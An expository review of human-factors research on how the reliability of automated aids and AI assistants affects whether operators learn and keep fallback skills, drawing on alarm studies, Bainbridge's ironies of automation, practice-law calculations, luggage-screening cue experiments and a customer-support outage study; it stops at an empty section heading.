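# How the Reliability of Automation Affects Whether Human Operators Learn and Keep Skills

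## What reliability and skill mean, and how their link is tested

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long studied what happens to a person's ability to do a job once a machine does part of it, and whether the machine's error rate makes a difference. For example, an operator might watch a chemical plant's gauges with an automated aid that sounds an alarm when it detects a fault and is usually right. If a software failure puts the aid out of service for a day after two years, the operator has to find the faults alone, and the question is how well they can still do it.

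Fallback skill is the human ability that a job needs only when its automation fails. An operator who works for two years with an aid that often errs has to read the gauges unprompted many times. An aid that hardly ever errs gives the operator little cause to read them, but it also provides two years of correct answers, which people can learn from. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether more reliable automation strengthens or weakens fallback skill.

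### Reliability

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation does or advises the right thing. An alarm can fail to sound when there is a fault (a miss) or sound when there is none (a false alarm). The table shows two invented aids that monitor the same 100 cases, 20 of which contain a fault.

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, alarm sounds (hit) | 10 | 20 |
| Fault, no alarm (miss) | 10 | 0 |
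| No fault, alarm sounds (false alarm) | 0 | 10 |
| No fault, no alarm (correct rejection) | 80 | 70 |
| **Cases right** | **90 of 100** | **90 of 100** |
| Alarms that are right | 10 of 10 | 20 of 30 |
| Silences that are right | 80 of 90 | 70 of 70 |

Both aids are 90% reliable, but they leave the operator different work. With aid A, the operator can act on every alarm immediately but has to search the quiet cases for the ten faults it missed. With aid B, the operator can ignore the quiet cases but has to check 30 alarms to find the ten false ones. If people get better at what they practise, the first operator should get better at finding faults and the second at checking alarms. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports a difference in where participants looked. Misses drew their eyes away from a ground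 surveillance task, while false alarms made them slower to turn to the system gauges after an alert.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested a more extreme contrast between false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while using a deliberately awkward gauge to judge whether a system had left its safe range. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Each aid was right on 48 trials, or 60%. The false-alarm group took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds in the miss group and 0.82 seconds among people with no aid. It was also worse at telling failures from normal trials.

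False alarms do not always harm performance more than misses do. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a cockpit traffic alert that was right in 75% of encounters. One experiment had ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 encounters, and the next had four misses and 16 false alarms. Conflict detection and performance on a simulated flying task were both better in the second experiment. Its ratio of four false alarms to each miss is far less extreme than 32 to none, which may explain the disagreement.

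Reliability alone is even less informative when faults are rare. If only two cases in 100 contain a fault, an alarm that never sounds is 98% reliable. Designers usually make alarms easy to trigger, since a miss tends to do more harm than a false alarm. As a result, well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false, as Wickens and Colcombe note.

Most real aids make both kinds of error, misses and false alarms. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students look for threats in photographs with an aid that produced 21 hits, 59 correct rejections, 11 misses and 9 false alarms. The aid was right 80% of the time overall, but 70% of the time when it raised an alarm and 84% when it stayed silent. By the last 25 trials, 20 students were accepting more than 90% of silences without looking at the photographs. The group had split on alarms, with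 about as many students trusting nearly all of them as trusting almost none.

Aids that diagnose a problem or recommend an action can also give wrong advice. An operator who follows wrong advice makes what researchers call a commission error.

### Degree of automation

Degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does. At the low end, the machine points out information. At higher degrees, it diagnoses the problem, then recommends what to do, and at the highest it acts by itself. Degree of automation is separate from reliability, and experimenters can change either one while holding the other constant.

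Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, varied the degree of automation but held reliability constant. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The simplest aid diagnosed each fault and left the repair to the student. A more automated aid also listed the actions to take. The most automated aid carried out those actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. All three aids were given the same faults and made the same single error, so each got 18 of 19 diagnoses right during the aided part of the experiment. Any difference between the groups using these aids therefore came from the degree of automation. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, varied both reliability and the degree of automation in a single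 simulated luggage-screening task.

Outside the laboratory, highly automated equipment also tends to be highly reliable, because few organisations let a machine act alone until it rarely fails. When workers lose skill after their workplace adopts such equipment, it is therefore hard to tell whether the degree of automation or the reliability caused the loss.

### Four measures of what the operator can do

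Performance with the aid is how well the operator and the machine do together. Detection of the aid's errors is how often the operator notices that the machine is wrong. Complacency, which means checking the automation less than its error rate warrants, reduces detection. Return to manual is how well the operator takes over by hand just after the automation fails or is switched off. Unaided performance after a delay is how well the operator does the task alone days or months later.

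Manzey and colleagues took the first three measures from the same people. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, with the aid present only in the middle three. Students with an aid diagnosed close to 100% of the faults correctly, against about 91% for a group that worked by hand throughout. When the aid gave its one wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed that fault correctly. In the last block, when the formerly aided students worked by hand again, they diagnosed about as many faults correctly as they had in the first. Depending on the measure, this experiment could be cited as evidence that automation improves diagnosis, harms it, or leaves it unchanged.

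None of these results measures retained skill. The students returned to manual work about two hours after they had last done it, which left little time to forget anything. A takeover in mid-task also tests more than skill. An operator who takes over a plant during a fault may know every procedure but respond slowly because they need a minute to find out what state the plant is in.

Immediate tests of AI assistants have a similar limit. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 191 people worked on 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that had the solutions, and 163 worked without it. The experimenters then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. These problems tested unaided performance, but only within minutes of losing the help. People might have scored poorly because they hadn't learned or because they were unwilling to start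 working hard again, and a test a month later could give different results.

Psychologists who study training have long distinguished performance during practice from learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning by long-term retention or by transfer, meaning success under conditions that differ from practice, and they warn that performance during practice is often a poor guide to either. Studies of AI assistants have found a similar gap. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with an assistant finished a board game holding 27.3 of 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for players without one. In later rounds without the assistant they had no reliable advantage, and those who had scored higher with it tended to score lower alone (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker players may have relied on the assistant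 more, so the correlation does not prove that the help did harm, but a high score with the assistant was not a sign of a player's own skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people's results with AI overestimated their results afterwards.

Unaided performance after a delay is the measure that matters for plant operators, because it is the only one of the four that measures retained skill directly. It is also the slowest and most expensive to collect.

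### The experiment that would test the link

In the basic design, researchers recruit people who are new to a task, measure what they can already do, and randomly assign them to training groups. One group trains with an automated aid that is always right, others with aids that err at set rates, and one with no aid. All groups see the same cases and get the same feedback. The researchers then remove the aid and test everyone on new cases, and again weeks or months later. Skill acquisition is the gain from the starting level to the first test, and skill retention is how much of that gain remains at the second. For people who already have the skill, such as pilots or doctors, researchers use the same design to measure how much of their starting skill remains.

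The group with no aid is a necessary baseline. Suppose people who trained with a 70% reliable aid later outperform people who trained with a 99% reliable one. Without the unaided group, researchers couldn't tell whether the less reliable aid had helped people learn or had just harmed their learning less.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, works out a detailed version for people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. The paper offers a theory and simulations but no data from participants. Its design has three assistants. One is always right and is described that way, one errs at a stated rate, and one is described as having that same error rate but never errs. The third assistant separates the effect of believing that an aid is fallible from the effect of encountering its errors. The main test comes months later, without the assistant and on new topics. Trattner would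 add an unaided test at the end of practice, because without it a low score months later could mean either that people never learned or that they learned and forgot. The extra test also gives people some practice, which the analysis has to account for.

An unreliable aid can also make people warier without making them more skilled. An operator who has seen the aid miss many faults may report faults more readily, and so catch more of them, without reading the gauges any better. In Trattner's simulation, a shift towards caution with no learning lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on claims that deserved acceptance and raised it by 4.3 points on claims that deserved rejection or suspended judgment. A sound test therefore includes many normal cases and scores them separately from the faults.

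Sample size is a further obstacle. Trattner calculates that it would take about 530 people in each group to show that the groups' later accuracy differs by less than two percentage points, and all of them would have to come back months afterwards.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, used luggage-screening aids of different reliabilities and examined both reliance on the aid and the acquisition of visual skill. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans and gave them AI help during training, during the later task, in both phases or in neither. This separates the effects of help in training from its effects during the task, but the study varied only whether people had an aid, not the aid's error rate. The logic-puzzle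 study varied how much it cost participants to ask for help. In Trattner's reading, the literature does not yet establish how an assistant's perceived reliability, by changing how much people check, affects what they can do later.

### The 70% threshold

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on diagnostic automation, which infers from raw data whether something is wrong. Their often-cited estimate is that people tend to perform worse with an aid below about 70% reliability than with no aid. *Predicting the Effects of Automation Reliability Rates on Human-Automation Team Performance* (Hillesheim and Rusnock, 2016) summarises this and related work as showing a benefit above 80%, little effect between 70% and 80%, and harm below 70%. Poor aids do harm partly because people keep relying on them when they would do better to ignore them.

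The threshold is an average over particular tasks, and it varies with the task and the kind of error. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes an aid that was right only 70% of the time but still made fault inspection faster and more accurate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found the benefits of aids most evident on difficult tasks. Hillesheim and Rusnock themselves found a much higher threshold when they simulated a tablet game in which the automation steers spaceships without being asked. Even at 90% reliability, the human and the machine together scored below the human alone, because the player had to notice and redraw every wrong route. Dixon and colleagues tested two aids that were each 60% reliable. People did clearly worse with the one that gave false alarms than with no aid, while the one that missed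 failures did not significantly change how well people detected them.

All of these comparisons measure performance with the aid switched on. They help a designer decide whether an alarm is worth installing, but they don't measure learning. An aid that is right 60% of the time might hinder an operator every day for two years and still leave that operator well practised at reading gauges when an outage occurs, or it might only confuse the operator and create a habit of ignoring alarms.

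## The case that reliable automation deprives operators of practice

If people keep a skill by using it, more reliable automation should make them less able to do the job alone, because it leaves them fewer cases to work through by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft flight decks.

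### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, often because they regard human operators as inefficient and unreliable. The operator does the rest, usually watching the automation and taking over when conditions become abnormal.

An operator who takes over from automation must steady the plant by hand and work out what is wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. A veteran who has spent years monitoring may therefore handle the controls like a beginner. Clumsy control also makes the plant's response harder to interpret, because a strange reading could come from the fault or from the operator's own correction.

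Lack of practice also weakens operators' reasoning. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because people understand and remember little of it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research by Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that unused skills decay faster on cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than on physical ones. If so, an operator's ability to diagnose faults may fade before their manual control skills do.

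The cases left to the operator are also harder than those the machine handles. When an operator has to step in, something has usually gone wrong, and the process may need unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

She doubted that monitoring keeps people in practice. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also stop checking automation that has worked well for a long time, and those who have to log its readings can copy down numbers without taking them in. Hiring unskilled monitors to call a supervisor when something looks wrong doesn't solve the problem. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), restating the argument, notes that they would not know what to look for. The supervisor may also be out of practice.

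Much of this case concerns the degree of automation, not its reliability. A controller that runs the whole plant takes away the manual work whether it fails once a week or once a year. Reliability matters because operators do some of that work again each time the automation fails. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. The most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. She reported no experiment that compared systems with different failure rates.

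The psychologist James Reason wrote in *Human Error* (1990) that automatic control that seldom fails "denies operators the opportunity for practising" basic control skills. Macroresilience's blog post *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* quotes this passage and a similar one by Duncan (1987). Duncan argues that as a plant becomes more reliable, operators have fewer chances to intervene, and the remaining interventions become more demanding.

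The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned through years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Macroresilience gives the example of derivatives traders. Those who spent their careers using simple pricing tools can usually sense when a complex system is malfunctioning, but newcomers who have only used the complex system may not. Returning to the simple tools is also hard by then, because the newcomers have no experience with them.

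### How much practice a reliable machine leaves

Suppose a plant produces 1,000 cases in a year of 250 working days, and a new operator does by hand only the cases that the machine gets wrong. If the machine is 99% reliable, the operator does ten cases by hand that year, or one every 25 working days.

The calculation converts these counts into skill using the power law of practice, which is commonly used to describe how people speed up as they repeat a task. In its simplest form, the time taken on the nth attempt is the time taken on the first attempt multiplied by n to the power of −0.3. The exponent varies between tasks, and −0.3 is assumed here.

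| Reliability | Cases done by hand | Working days between cases | Time on the last case (first case = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 10 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 250 | 1.00 |

These figures are illustrative and do not come from data. They assume that the operator notices every failure and resolves it correctly, that failures are evenly spaced, that all cases are equally hard, and that the operator learns nothing from the cases the machine handles. The power law describes speed, but an operator also needs to be accurate.

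Under these assumptions, the first large cut in practice does little harm. An operator with a 50% reliable machine handles half as many cases as one with no machine, but ends the year only about a quarter slower. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate doubles the time the operator takes per case. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the operator take twice as long, compared with about 7% longer when reliability rises from 50% to 60%.

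Researchers dispute the exact form of the curve. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, fitted an exponent of 0.41 to people's times on a memory task, after allowing for a minimum time that practice could not reduce. With that exponent, each tenfold cut in failures would multiply the time above that minimum by about 2.6. *Refining the Law of Practice* found that a delayed exponential fitted most of the tasks it examined better than a power law. That formula allows for slow progress over the first few attempts, followed by faster gains and then diminishing returns. If learning starts that slowly, ten cases a year might teach an operator little more than one does, and the steepest loss of skill would come at a slightly lower level of reliability than the table suggests.

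The operator may still get less practice in total than the job requires. According to Anderson (1982), reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice. If each case took half an hour, the operator would get 250 hours of practice in the year with the 50% reliable machine, 50 hours with the 90% machine, and five hours with the 99% machine.

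Forgetting between cases would make matters worse. Anderson and colleagues combined practice and forgetting in one equation:

strength = t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d)

Each t is the time since one past practice, and d sets how quickly the benefit of that practice fades. Strength therefore grows with each practice and shrinks as time passes. The time a person needs beyond the fixed minimum is inversely proportional to strength.

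Suppose d is 0.6, close to the value that best fitted one of their data sets, and a machine improves from 90% to 99% reliable. The operator now gets ten practice cases instead of 100, which alone cuts strength to about a third. The gaps between cases are also ten times as long, which cuts the remaining strength to a quarter. At the next failure, strength is about one-twelfth of what it would have been at 90% reliability. The size of the drop depends heavily on d, which ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 in fits to other experiments.

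An experiment by the same researchers tested people after a gap similar to the one between the 99.9% machine's failures, which is 250 working days, or about a calendar year. Eleven people had practised recalling the days and hours of sports sessions, about 160 times per item, and returned after an average of 380 days. Their error rate rose from 2.1% in the last session before the break to 14.2% in the first session after it. One session of practice brought it down to 1.7%, but an operator in an emergency has to perform on the first attempt.

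The same comparison shows that missed practice limits new learning much less for veterans than for beginners. By the power law alone, someone who has already done 5,000 cases by hand would be only about 3% faster after another 500. If a reliable machine handles those 500 instead, the veteran misses almost no new learning, so any serious loss has to come from forgetting. Studies of pilots and doctors are mostly about experienced people like this.

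Operators may also miss some of the failures. Many of the students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues followed the aid's one wrong diagnosis, and so got no practice at correcting it. If operators overlook half the errors of a 99% reliable machine, they get five practice cases instead of ten. Bainbridge's point about monitoring suggests that people overlook a larger share of errors as the machine improves, which would make skill decline even more steeply as reliability nears 100%. She recommended that automation fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

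An operator's practice depends on both how many machines they oversee and how reliable each one is. Steve Waldman made this point in a comment on the Macroresilience post, using the example of one pilot overseeing 50 drones. If each drone were 99% reliable and produced 1,000 cases a year, the pilot would handle 500 failures a year, as many as the operator of one machine that is right half the time. The blog's author replied that this could work if the drones called for help when they needed it, since no one can actively watch that many at once.

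### Why easier practice can teach less

The calculation treats every practice case as equally useful, but conditions that help people perform well during practice can leave them performing worse later. In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) brought together experiments on learning movements and words. They gave a crisis in a nuclear power plant as a prime example of when people need a skill long after they trained for it.

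In one of these experiments (Shea and Morgan, 1979), people learned three rapid arm movements. One group practised each movement in a separate block, while another practised all three in random order. The blocked group was faster during practice, but ten days later the random group was faster, even when the test was also in blocks.

Frequent feedback had a similar effect. Schmidt and three colleagues (1989) taught people to make an arm movement in a set time. Some people were told their error after every attempt, and others saw a summary of their errors after every 15 attempts. Feedback on every attempt produced the most accurate practice, but two days later, with no feedback, the group that had received summaries did best. Schmidt and Bjork suggested that frequent feedback can become part of the task, so that performance suffers when it stops. It may also keep people from learning to detect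 their own errors.

An aid that is always right could have the same effect on an operator, although none of these experiments used automation. Feedback also follows a person's own attempt, whereas an aid's advice often comes before the attempt and can replace it. Schmidt and Bjork's general principle, that practice helps most when it exercises the mental processes the later test requires, carries over more easily. An operator who confirms an aid's correct diagnoses all day is practising confirmation rather than the fault-finding needed during an outage.

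Spreading practice out often improves retention, a finding from the same research that counts against the simple version of the argument. Landauer and Bjork (1978) had people learn names and tested them on each name three times. When the tests came one after another, people got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. With four or five other items between tests, they got about 43% right during practice and 41% later. Gaps that grew longer from one test to the next gave the best final result, 48%. Operators might therefore learn more from each failure when failures are moderately rare than when they are frequent.

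However, these groups took the same number of tests, while a more reliable machine makes practice cases both fewer and further apart. The gaps in the experiment were also short enough that people could still recall many of the names. An operator who waits months for the next failure may have forgotten how to handle it.

Reliable machines may also reduce the variety of an operator's practice. Madhavan and Gonzalez (2010), in *The relationship between stimulus-response mappings and the detection of novel stimuli*, tested the effect of variety in a simulated luggage-screening task. Two groups of 11 students each searched 450 X-ray images for objects that they had just memorised as threats. Threats stayed the same throughout for the consistent group, while for the varied group an object that was a threat in one round could be harmless in another. Both groups, along with 11 students who had no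 training, then searched 150 images for threats they had never seen.

The consistent group learned faster and was better at telling threats from harmless bags throughout training. On the new threats, however, the varied group had the highest average score, and the consistent group did no better than the untrained students. The evidence for this reversal is weak. The paper reports an F statistic of 1.92 with a p-value of 0.051, but an F of that size with so few people corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The test also came only ten minutes after training. The students worked without an automated aid, so the experiment measured transfer to new objects, not the effect of reliability.

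If varied practice does help, a machine that rarely fails also limits operators' skill by exposing them to fewer kinds of fault. Suppose a plant has 20 equally common kinds of fault. An operator who handles 100 faults will probably meet all or nearly all of the kinds, but one who handles ten will meet about eight on average. The next fault the less practiced operator faces is more likely than not to be of a kind they have never handled.

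### What the argument predicts

If lack of practice matters most, operators' skill when tested without the automation should fall as reliability rises, and fall most steeply as reliability approaches 100%. Operators should lose more skill when the automation goes from 99% to 99.9% reliable than when it goes from 80% to 90%. This difference should be largest among those who learned the job with the automation already in place.

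Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, expresses a similar idea as a formula for the smallest share of the work that people must do to keep their skill constant:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the rate at which the AI fails, φ is how quickly people learn from failures, and γ is how quickly unused skill erodes. As failures become rarer, π shrinks and h approaches 1, so people have to do nearly all the work themselves to keep their skill. With assumed failure rates of 30% in software development and 10% in radiology, Bauer calculates that people would have to do 75% and 92% of the work, respectively. These results depend on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they also learn from its correct answers, or from ordinary cases they do themselves, they could keep their skill while doing less of the work.

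*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model of practice and forgetting with a different curve, in which human skill holds up until the AI's capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses. Below a certain level of skill, recovery becomes extremely slow, because in the model people need some skill to learn more. Like the practice count, the model predicts that occasional failures strengthen human skill, but the sharpest loss comes well before the AI is perfect. The scale measures capability, so 0.85 does not translate directly into 85% reliability.

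The least reliable machine is not necessarily the best one for training operators. In the practice count, more failures always mean more skill, but the gains shrink quickly. Going from 100 failures to 500 cuts the operator's time from 0.25 to 0.15 of its starting value, and the 400 extra failures may do a lot of damage to the plant.

Frequent failures may also teach less than one would expect from their number. Bjork (2018) points out that a difficulty helps only learners who have the knowledge or skill to deal with it. A beginner who cannot yet diagnose a fault gains little from encountering four a day, and may mistake the machine's wrong answers for right ones. Schmidt and Bjork note that people with very little practice remembered more after blocked practice than after random practice, so beginners may need some easy, predictable cases first.

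Trust and workload set further limits. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also cited a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. These operators get plenty of practice, but they may be too busy to learn much from each case.

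In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) study this trade-off with a theoretical model of a firm that decides how much work to leave to its staff. They argue that workers build skill best with a system that mostly works but sometimes fails, so a firm may keep its workers most involved at intermediate reliability. If they are right, skill would rise and then fall as reliability increased. An experiment that compared only 90% and 99% reliable aids could not distinguish this pattern from a steady decline. It would also need a group whose aid was wrong much more often, perhaps in half the cases.

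## The case that accurate automation teaches its users

Operators, particularly beginners, may learn from the cases a machine handles, although the simplest form of the practice argument assumes they learn nothing from them. If an aid flags a gauge reading that a trainee would have missed, and the fault is real, the trainee learns what that fault looks like. Teachers call a problem presented with its solution a worked example, and someone who learns a job with an accurate aid gets one in almost every case.

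These examples could help learners because an accurate cue lets them study the feature that matters, and a correct verdict then lets them connect that feature with the right answer. Both benefits depend on the aid being right, since beginners may believe its wrong verdicts.

A simple calculation shows how much errors dilute the examples. Suppose that half of all cases contain a fault, that the aid errs equally often on faulty and normal cases, and that the trainee has no other source of answers. If the aid is 90% reliable, then 90% of the cases it calls faulty really are faulty, and so are 10% of the cases it calls normal. The trainee has to learn from the contrast between these two groups, which is 80 percentage points. For an aid with reliability r, the contrast is

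r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1

| Reliability | Contrast between the groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 20 |
| 90% | 80 |
| 99% | 98 |
| 99.9% | 99.8 |

Raising reliability from 60% to 90% makes the contrast four times as large, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the contrast. Under the assumptions of the practice calculation, by contrast, the first improvement increases the time an operator needs when working alone by about 50%, and the second doubles it. If people learn both from correct examples and from their own practice, their skill could rise with reliability over most of the range and fall only as reliability approaches 100%.

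### Luggage screening with and without a cue

Goh compared aids of two different reliabilities and then tested people without an aid, which few experiments have done. Participants searched images of luggage for a target. In the first session, some had a direct cue, a green circle around the spot where the aid had detected a possible target. Others had an indirect cue, a green border around the whole image, which showed that the aid had detected something but not where. In the second session everyone worked without an aid, and a control group worked without one in both sessions.

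People who had used an aid did better in the second session than the controls, even though the controls had done the whole first session by hand. The advantage was greatest among people who had used the more reliable direct cue. The practice argument predicts that the controls would do best and that people who had used the more reliable cue would do worst.

Goh also recorded eye movements. People with the direct cue inspected the target for longer than people with the indirect cue, and Goh suggests this could have helped them recognise targets later.

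An experiment without any aid makes that explanation more plausible. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 people search X-ray images of bags for knives over several days. Each session had 300 bags, 60 of them with a knife. Between the first session and the fourth, the share of knives that people found rose from 71% to 80%. They improved because they recognized more of the knives they looked at, 77% in the first session and 89% in the fourth. They did not look at more of the knives (69% at the start and 66% at the end).

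In this kind of task, people mainly learn to recognise what they are looking at, and without help they often don't look at the target. At a rate of 69%, a person looks at about 41 of the 60 knives in a session. If an accurate circle drew their eyes to every knife, they would look at all 60, nearly 50% more, in the same number of bags. They would lose some practice at searching, but that practice had not made people more likely to look at the knife.

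A wrong circle does more harm than a wrong border, because people tend to concentrate on the marked area and neglect the rest of the image. The learner then studies a harmless object and misses the real target. A wrong border leaves the whole image to search, as a correct one does. This could explain why Goh also found that, while the aid was on, higher reliability mattered for people with the direct cue but made little difference to those with the indirect cue. Liechty also found that the value of a location cue depends on its reliability. At 90% reliability, a cue to the knife's location improved detection more than a recommendation to stop or pass the bag. At 60%, neither aid helped. Liechty compared knife detection with and without the aids, which doesn't show what people learned from them.

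Goh's experiment had only two sessions, so it measured whether people learned the skill, not whether they kept it over months. The skill may also not transfer fully to unfamiliar weapons. In a fifth session, McCarley and colleagues replaced the knives with a set that looked different. People found 76% of the new knives, down from 80% in the session before, although overall they could still tell bags with knives from bags without better than when they started. A screener who learned from an aid's circles would probably lose some of the advantage on weapons the aid had never marked.

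Goh also wrote a 2005 conference paper with Wiegmann and Madhavan on the same two cues. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, cites it as evidence that people who have used an aid can outperform people who haven't after the aid is removed, and that cueing could serve as training for visual search. The conference paper and the dissertation are from the same year and concern the same task, so they may not be independent evidence.

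### A null result with simulated cells

Swanson's own experiment found no clear effect on learning. In it, 115 students played the part of a doctor screening cell samples. Each picture appeared for two seconds and showed five irregular shapes. In half of the pictures, one shape was more distorted than the others. The students had to report whether they had seen an abnormal cell. Four groups of 23 worked with an aid for 150 trials and then without it for 50. A fifth group worked without an aid throughout.

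All four aids were equally good at telling normal samples from abnormal ones, but they differed in how strong the evidence had to be before they gave a verdict. One gave a verdict on every trial and was right 84% of the time. The other three gave no verdict on doubtful samples, so the verdicts they did give were right more often, at 90%, 94% and 96%. The table converts Swanson's percentages into approximate numbers for the 150 aided trials.

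| Verdicts that are right | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Trials with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 126 | 24 | 0 |
| 90% | 111 | 12 | 27 |
| 94% | 90 | 6 | 54 |
| 96% | 68 | 3 | 79 |

While the aids were on, students who had one detected abnormal cells better than students who did not. In the last 50 trials, all four groups that had used an aid still scored higher than the unaided group, but the differences were not statistically significant. Scores also did not differ significantly between the group whose aid always gave a verdict and the three groups whose aids sometimes did not. Swanson concluded that practice with an aid had been at least as useful as practice without one. The data fit that conclusion, but they also fit a moderate benefit or a small harm.

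The experiment is even weaker evidence about reliability, because the aids with more accurate verdicts also gave fewer of them. Students with the 96% aid saw 21 fewer wrong verdicts than students with the 84% aid, which should have helped them if errors mislead learners. They also saw 58 fewer correct verdicts, which should have hurt them if correct verdicts work as examples. And they had 79 trials to judge for themselves, which should have helped if practice matters most. These effects could have cancelled out. If reliability means the share of all trials on which the aid gave the right verdict, the ranking of the aids reverses, because the aid with the most accurate verdicts was right on only 45% of trials, against 84% for the aid that gave a verdict on every trial.

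Small groups add to the uncertainty. With 23 people in each, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. The range of reliabilities was also narrow, with no aid that was usually wrong or nearly perfect.

The task also gave students little chance to learn as Goh's participants may have. The aid's message appeared briefly before the picture and gave no location. A student who read "abnormal" but didn't find the odd cell within two seconds never found out which one it was. As Swanson describes the procedure, the students also got no feedback on their answers. Every picture used a different basic shape, so they couldn't memorise what an abnormal cell looks like, as a screener can memorise what a knife looks like. Swanson proposed a follow-up with a ring around the suspicious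 cell, which would test the teaching argument better.

### Customer support during outages

Some of the most cited evidence that people learn from an AI assistant comes from *Generative AI at Work*. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a US software company. The company introduced an assistant based on a large language model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies during live chats and linked to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, with emphasis on those of the best agents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

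With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more customer problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not get faster overall and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this faster progress a learning curve, because agents could have produced the same results by following suggestions without learning anything.

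The researchers could partly tell the difference by studying software failures, which occasionally stopped the assistant for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for instance, an engineer's load test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from its usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The researchers compared the length of chats during large outages with that of chats before agents had the assistant.

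If an outage came a month after agents started using the assistant, they were not much faster than before they had it. After three months, they finished chats faster even with the assistant down. The analysis adjusted for how long each agent had been in the job, so ordinary experience should not account for the whole change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then split the agents by how closely they had followed the assistant's suggestions in their first month. Those who had followed them most became much faster during outages, while those who had often departed from them did not, even after long access. If relying on an aid made people lose skill, the heaviest users should have done worst in an outage. The researchers suggest that agents learned by trying unfamiliar replies, such as pausing to recap the problem, and seeing how customers responded.

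However, agents chose how closely to follow the advice, so the heaviest users may simply have been more willing or able to learn. The outage estimates are also noisy. Chats were an estimated 15–25% shorter during outages, compared with 10–15% shorter when the assistant was working. It would be odd for agents to work faster without suggestions than with them, and the researchers note that the chats during outages may have been of a different kind. Some agents also kept their suggestions because crashes didn't always affect everyone. But that alone would make agents look faster from the start, and the gain appeared only over time.

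Chat length is a limited measure of skill. The company's data didn't include whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so agents might have become quicker during outages without becoming better at diagnosis. Memorising a few effective phrases would also save an agent time, but it would improve unaided performance less than learning how to fix the software.

The study provides evidence that people can learn from advice that is often good. It did not vary the assistant's error rate, so it provides no evidence that people learn more when the advice is right more often. The assistant also took away little practice, since agents adopted only 38% of its suggestions on average and regularly handled chats in which it offered none.

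### Where the argument should hold

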